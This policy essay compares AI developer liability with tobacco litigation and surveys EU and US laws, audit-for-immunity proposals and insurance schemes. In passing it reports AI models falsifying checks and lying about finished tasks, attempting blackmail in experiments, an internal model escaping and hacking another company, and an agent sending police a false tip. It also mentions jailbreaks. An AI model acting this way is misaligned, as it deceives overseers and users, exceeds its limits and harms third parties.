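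Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that keeping thorough records reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its exposure to claims. They also cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, even though few tugs carried one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. An AI developer could therefore lose a case for skipping a cheap test even if its rivals skipped it too.

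Test records help a developer if it fixes the dangers it finds, but hurt it if it releases the model anyway. The developer has to decide whether to test before it knows what it will find, so if fixing a serious flaw would mean a long delay, it may prefer not to test.

AI companies have so far published a good deal about their models' faults. Ramakrishnan cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which companies reported that models had falsified checks and lied to users about finishing tasks. Anthropic published experiments in 2025 in which models attempted blackmail. Cigarette makers volunteered nothing comparable about their products, so these reports are good evidence that fear of lawsuits has not stopped AI companies from looking for dangers.

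The reports are weaker evidence that liability has no effect. Most describe tests or general tendencies rather than harm to someone who could sue. No jury has yet made an AI developer pay because of what its own tests revealed. Nobody outside the companies knows which tests they decided not to run or publish. The companies also have other reasons to publish, such as winning the trust of customers and governments. California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose some of their safety measures. If plaintiffs start to win large awards by quoting such reports, the companies may publish less.

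### Harm done by people who misuse a model

The cigarette makers' best defence was that smokers had accepted the risk. An AI developer cannot use that defence against someone injured in a cyberattack, because the victim never chose to use the model that helped the attacker. The developer can still argue that the attacker caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a user who jailbreaks a model, or tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. To escape liability with this argument, the developer would have to prove who the user was and that the jailbreak took place. It might also have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

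According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a company for someone else's misuse of its product only if the company could not have foreseen it. AI companies would find that hard to argue, because they have warned publicly about misuse. But some courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that shields them from most such claims. Weil considers guns a poor comparison because AI developers can block some harmful uses and keep the useful ones, while nobody can make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder.

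Courts have been stricter about people who keep dangerous materials. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court ruled that anyone who holds anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are similarly responsible for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate. These examples fit a developer that lets a thief copy a dangerous model better than one that sells access to the public, which is closer to a gun maker.

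Strict liability for all misuse would go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a database and steal from it. Few people would want the developer to pay for that, just as few would want a good programming teacher to pay. Under a negligence rule, a court can ask whether the developer should have noticed what this user was doing.

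Even a victim with a sympathetic case may be unable to prove causation. If a model made the difference in only 40 per cent of attacks, no victim could meet the usual "more likely than not" standard. As more companies release similar models, a developer can also argue that the attacker would have used another one. The reasoning in *Zuchowicz* would help victims who can show that the developer was careless, because a jury could then infer that the carelessness caused the harm.

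Some victims could not use product liability law, because it covers only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. It would not apply if a thief stole a model from a developer's computers, or if a model escaped while the developer was using it internally. Ramakrishnan reports that one internally used model has already escaped and hacked into another company. Victims in such cases could still sue for negligence.

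Other harms are too indirect for any of these rules to cover. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model, which helps its rivals catch up. A leading developer then rushes out its next system to stay ahead, and that system causes a disaster. The first company made the disaster more likely, but no court would make it pay.

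## Laws and proposals that would change what AI developers pay

For forty years, cigarette makers avoided paying for the harm they caused. Then they paid a charge that didn't depend on how dangerous their cigarettes were. They hid evidence of the harm throughout. Lawmakers are now changing the rules that determine whether AI developers could do the same. So far, the European Union has made it easier for injured people to sue. Most of the American laws require developers to disclose more but leave victims to rely on ordinary tort law.

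### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay when a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm or damage to property. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the EU's liability rules for software exclude AI. He was probably thinking of a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has withdrawn.

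Two parts of the new directive would have helped smokers. Once a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Both rules should raise q, the share of the harm that a company expects to pay for.

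Companies can still avoid liability under the directive in several ways. Only individuals can claim, so a business that loses money in a cyberattack cannot. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The directive also does not treat information as a product, and a chatbot maker may argue that the chatbot's replies are only information.

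In most EU countries, a manufacturer can also avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Refusing to test doesn't help a company use this defense, because the defense depends on what science could have found, not on what the company knew. But the defense may protect developers from claims over dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect.

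The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault, including in claims against businesses that use AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claimants still depend on each country's law.

### American laws on frontier models and chatbots

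California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Injured people cannot sue under either law, but they can sue under California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, defined as those that can meet a user's social needs.

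| Law | In force from | Can injured people sue under it? | Most a company can owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Yes | The victim's full loss |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | The victim's loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

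Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $17 billion every quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

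A small fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it gives the company hardly any reason to delay a profitable model. The number of violations can matter more than the fine for each one. In New Mexico, penalties of $5,000 each added up to $375 million against Meta. But it is harder to count thousands of violations when a developer fails to publish a safety report than when a company misleads thousands of children.

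The disclosure laws may still affect lawsuits. If a developer breaks its own published safety plan and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyer can use the plan as evidence of carelessness. The developer can reduce that risk by following the plan, but also by promising less in it.

Illinois does more to prevent companies from hiding evidence. Its law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on what auditors can see and what companies must keep and publish, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An auditor may also find problems that the company has missed, and a company can't report an incident until it notices it. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and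 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the authorities months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs.

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to take extra precautions with users they know are minors. A plaintiff who wins a suit under the law recovers legal fees, so lawyers can afford to bring claims that would otherwise cost more than they were worth. A company can reduce what it owes by following the rules. Makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT may argue that the law does not cover them. Another California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that the victim was partly to blame.

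### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, announced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide (Office of Senator Josh Hawley: *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). OpenAI could then no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

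The National Law Review reports that victims would have four years to sue. A business that used another company's AI could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The solvency condition could matter, because Kahn reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, but a victim might still struggle to collect from a company with no American assets.

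The bill would also cover harm that happened before it passed. Payments for that harm would compensate victims but would not give a developer a financial reason to make its next model safer. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

Two newer proposals concern harm by AI agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

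The Trump administration also favours liability, but mainly under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that this would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between a developer and its customer.

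### Federal laws that would override state laws

A federal law could also help developers avoid paying, as the federal warning label did for cigarette makers. An AI law that sets federal safety rules and overrides state "requirements" could block injury claims if courts count jury awards as requirements.

Several drafts would override state AI laws. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models. That draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but nobody had published its text.

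Whether victims lose anything will depend on how a federal law is worded. Congress could override state rules on testing and disclosure while explicitly leaving tort law alone. Ball's draft federal law does this by preserving state common law, the judge-made law on which most injury claims rest. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules but let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

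None of these drafts has become law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for outside checks

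Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license private organisations to set safety standards and audit AI developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that passed the audits would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by customers misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable if a model escaped while they were using it internally.

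The plan could reduce one incentive to hide evidence. A developer that does not fear misuse claims has less reason to avoid testing for misuse or to keep the results from an auditor. ARI (2025) makes the same point about offering immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. But victims of misuse could collect only from the person who misused the model, who may be unknown or unable to pay. A certified developer would also save no money on these claims by doing more than its auditor required.

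Developers would join Ball's plan only if they expected to pay more in liability without its protection than they would spend meeting its standards. Suppose misuse of a model causes $400 million of harm a year, and meeting the standards costs $30 million. A developer that expects to pay for a fifth of the harm would avoid $80 million in liability, so it joins. A developer that expects to pay for a twentieth would avoid only $20 million, so it stays out. Weak liability would make the plan less attractive to the companies it depends on.

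Cigarette makers controlled the research bodies that were supposed to investigate smoking, and AI developers might similarly look for lenient auditors. Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent auditor's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that used that auditor. This would give developers a reason to choose a strict one. But the commission might hesitate to cancel a licence because doing so would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball also suggests a weaker protection, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise.

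California has adopted the outside checks, apparently without the immunity. An early version of its SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against injury claims. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his plan, sponsored the bill, which passed the legislature on 30 August 2026, according to Fathom (2026). Transparency Coalition's account of the final law describes working groups that will write standards for auditors, but mentions no protection from lawsuits. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state. Fathom also reports that the governor published a plan in November for carrying out the state's new AI laws, and that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would set up a federal system of independent checks.

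### Compulsory insurance and no-fault funds

Neither Congress nor any state appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout's proposal for a mutual insurer resembles the American nuclear industry's system, which Ball's essay mentions as a possible long-term model. Each nuclear operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than that policy covers, all the operators contribute. Federal law limits the industry's liability to the total available, about $16 billion.

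A $16 billion AI fund would cover only 8 per cent of the $200 billion disaster Ramakrishnan imagines. If the law also capped liability at $16 billion, a company like Anthropic would stand to lose less than it does now. Compulsory insurance would do more for safety if the law required developers to be able to pay a minimum amount but didn't cap what they could owe, and if safer developers paid lower premiums.

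A no-fault fund pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. Ball cites America's vaccine injury programme, which delivers about 85 per cent of its spending to victims, compared with roughly half in tort cases. At those rates, a fund would need about $118 million to give victims $100 million, while the tort system would need about $200 million.

Vaccine makers finance America's vaccine injury compensation programme through a fixed tax on each dose, which does not fall if a vaccine becomes safer. A flat charge on AI use would have the same flaw, which was also the main fault of the 1998 tobacco settlement, although more of the money would reach the injured. Vaccine makers must also satisfy a regulator before selling a vaccine, while American AI developers generally face no such requirement. A fund could instead charge developers according to their safety records, but someone would have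 to measure safety well.

### The case against more liability

Ball accepts that tort law should cover many AI injuries. He objects mainly to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as telephone service. Since people can use intelligence for almost anything, a developer could foresee almost any kind of harm. He compares making a developer pay for misuse to charging one company for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

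This is a good argument against strict liability for every misuse, but it is weaker against liability for negligence. A telephone company cannot recognise fraud without listening to its customers' calls, but AI developers already monitor many uses and train models to refuse harmful requests. Ball himself imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day, and says it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with them while the developer did nothing. He would use certification to make developers act.

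Ball also worries about unpredictable liability, which in the 1980s made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine makers, day-care centres and many others. Juries with no technical expertise could set the first standards for AI, and Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. A law can reduce this uncertainty by listing what courts should consider. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill (2026) lists testing before release, security measures and means of human control.

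Liability could favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and insurance that a start-up cannot. It could also hurt large companies unfairly, because lawyers prefer to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if the start-up was more to blame.

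Ball expects that any liability rule would in practice be strict for developers of open-weight models, because a jury could always say that a closed model would have been safer. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make these developers strictly liable, for five years after release, for foreseeable catastrophes. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. Supporters can answer that if releasing a model's weights makes a catastrophe more likely, the developer should take that into account. Lawmakers can protect small firms more directly by exempting them. SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

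The remaining objection is that liability would deprive the public of useful inventions. Ball points out that COVID vaccines and rocket launches benefited from limits on liability. But regulators reviewed the vaccines, and American launch companies must insure against injuring the public. These examples better support limiting liability in exchange for other safeguards, as Ball's plan would, than limiting it without any.

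For ordinary commercial uses, Ball would like AI companies and their customers to divide the risk by contract. A reader replied that the main dispute is about injured third parties, who have no contract with the developer. Ball had suggested that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but they would have no say in the terms. Ball accepts that contracts would not deal with catastrophes. He doubts that liability would do much better, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses, and suggests technical standards or shared insurance for those risks.
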